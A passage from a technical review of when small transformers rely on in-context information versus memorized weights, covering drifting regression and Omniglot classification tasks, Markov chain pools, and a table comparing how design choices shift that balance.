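where $\tilde\theta_t$ is a fresh random draw. With α at 1 the wave never changes, which corresponds to a pool of one. With α at 0 every step brings a new wave, much like an unlimited pool. The amount of noise in the ten points sets how reliable the context is.

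In the classification task, each of the 1,623 Omniglot characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1, that could flip between steps. The context showed two labelled drawings, including one of the character to be classified, and the experimenters made some labels wrong. To test whether a trained network relied on the context or on the current training task, they gave it a context from a conflicting task and measured which task's answer its output was closer to.

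After 50,000 steps, networks trained on stable tasks relied mostly on their weights, and networks trained on changing tasks used the context if it was reliable. (One heading in the paper reverses the first result, but the text and Ku and colleagues' ICLR 2026 slides give it as above.) The exception was the classification task, where networks with perfectly reliable labels kept using the context even when the hidden labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that memorizing 1,623 labels was too hard to learn when copying already worked.

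They tested this by reducing the number of characters to 100, which makes memorizing easier. In the standard version, the network first used the context to predict labels. In the reduced version, it first used labels stored in its weights and later switched to the context. The starting strategy depended on the number of items to memorize, as it does with a pool of chains. The later switch is also plausible because, by a hand calculation, each label flipped about 25 times during the run, so stored labels kept going out of date.

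The regression result is confounded because averaging successive draws both makes the wave change more slowly and keeps its amplitude and phase closer to their means. At α = 0.8, they vary only a third as much as the fresh draws. A network that stores one average wave therefore does better at high α, whether or not it follows the drift. The classification task doesn't have this problem, because its labels are evenly split between 0 and 1 at any flip rate.

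The equivalent for Markov chains would be to replace a few chains in the pool every few hundred steps. Ku et al.'s results suggest that this would favour bigram inference, since a stored matrix would be useful only until its chain left the pool. The experiment would measure the replacement rate at which retrieval stops helping.

### The choices compared

| Choice | Direction of the shift | Strength of the evidence |
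|---|---|---|
| Wider network | towards retrieval | good: seven widths at equal compute |
| Larger MLP hidden layer | towards retrieval | fair: Markov chains and urns agree |
| More attention heads | no clear shift | limited: 1 and 16 heads tried |
| Two states instead of ten | towards retrieval | weak: the strategies nearly coincide |
| Tokens that encode transitions | removes unigram retrieval | fair: one experiment with a clear reason |
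| Learned instead of rotary positions | towards unigram retrieval | fair: a full map, but one study |
| Falling learning rate | towards memorizing, if at all | weak: depends on warm-up and run length |
| Larger batches | towards generalization in image tasks | mixed: no effect on Markov chains |
| Tasks that change during training | towards the context, if it is reliable | good for two other tasks, untested on Markov chains |

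The most common mistake with these choices is to stop training too early. With a pool of 128 chains, the network generalizes at step 1,000, so a run that ends there can't distinguish an intervention that prevents the return of retrieval from one that only delays it. Training should continue well past the point where the training loss falls below that of ideal bigram inference, or the result should be reported with the step at which the run ended.

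A comparison between network sizes needs checkpoints from the whole run, so that readers can compare the networks at equal steps and at equal compute. If these two comparisons rank the networks differently, the difference is probably one of speed. Near the first threshold, the seed alone can decide the phase, so a difference between one run with a design change and one without it may be due only to chance.

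Readers comparing papers can also easily credit a result to the wrong design choice. Kirsch et al. and Ku et al. used learned position embeddings, while Park et al.'s main network used rotary ones. In Park et al.'s experiments, changing only the type of embedding moved the threshold by a factor of four.
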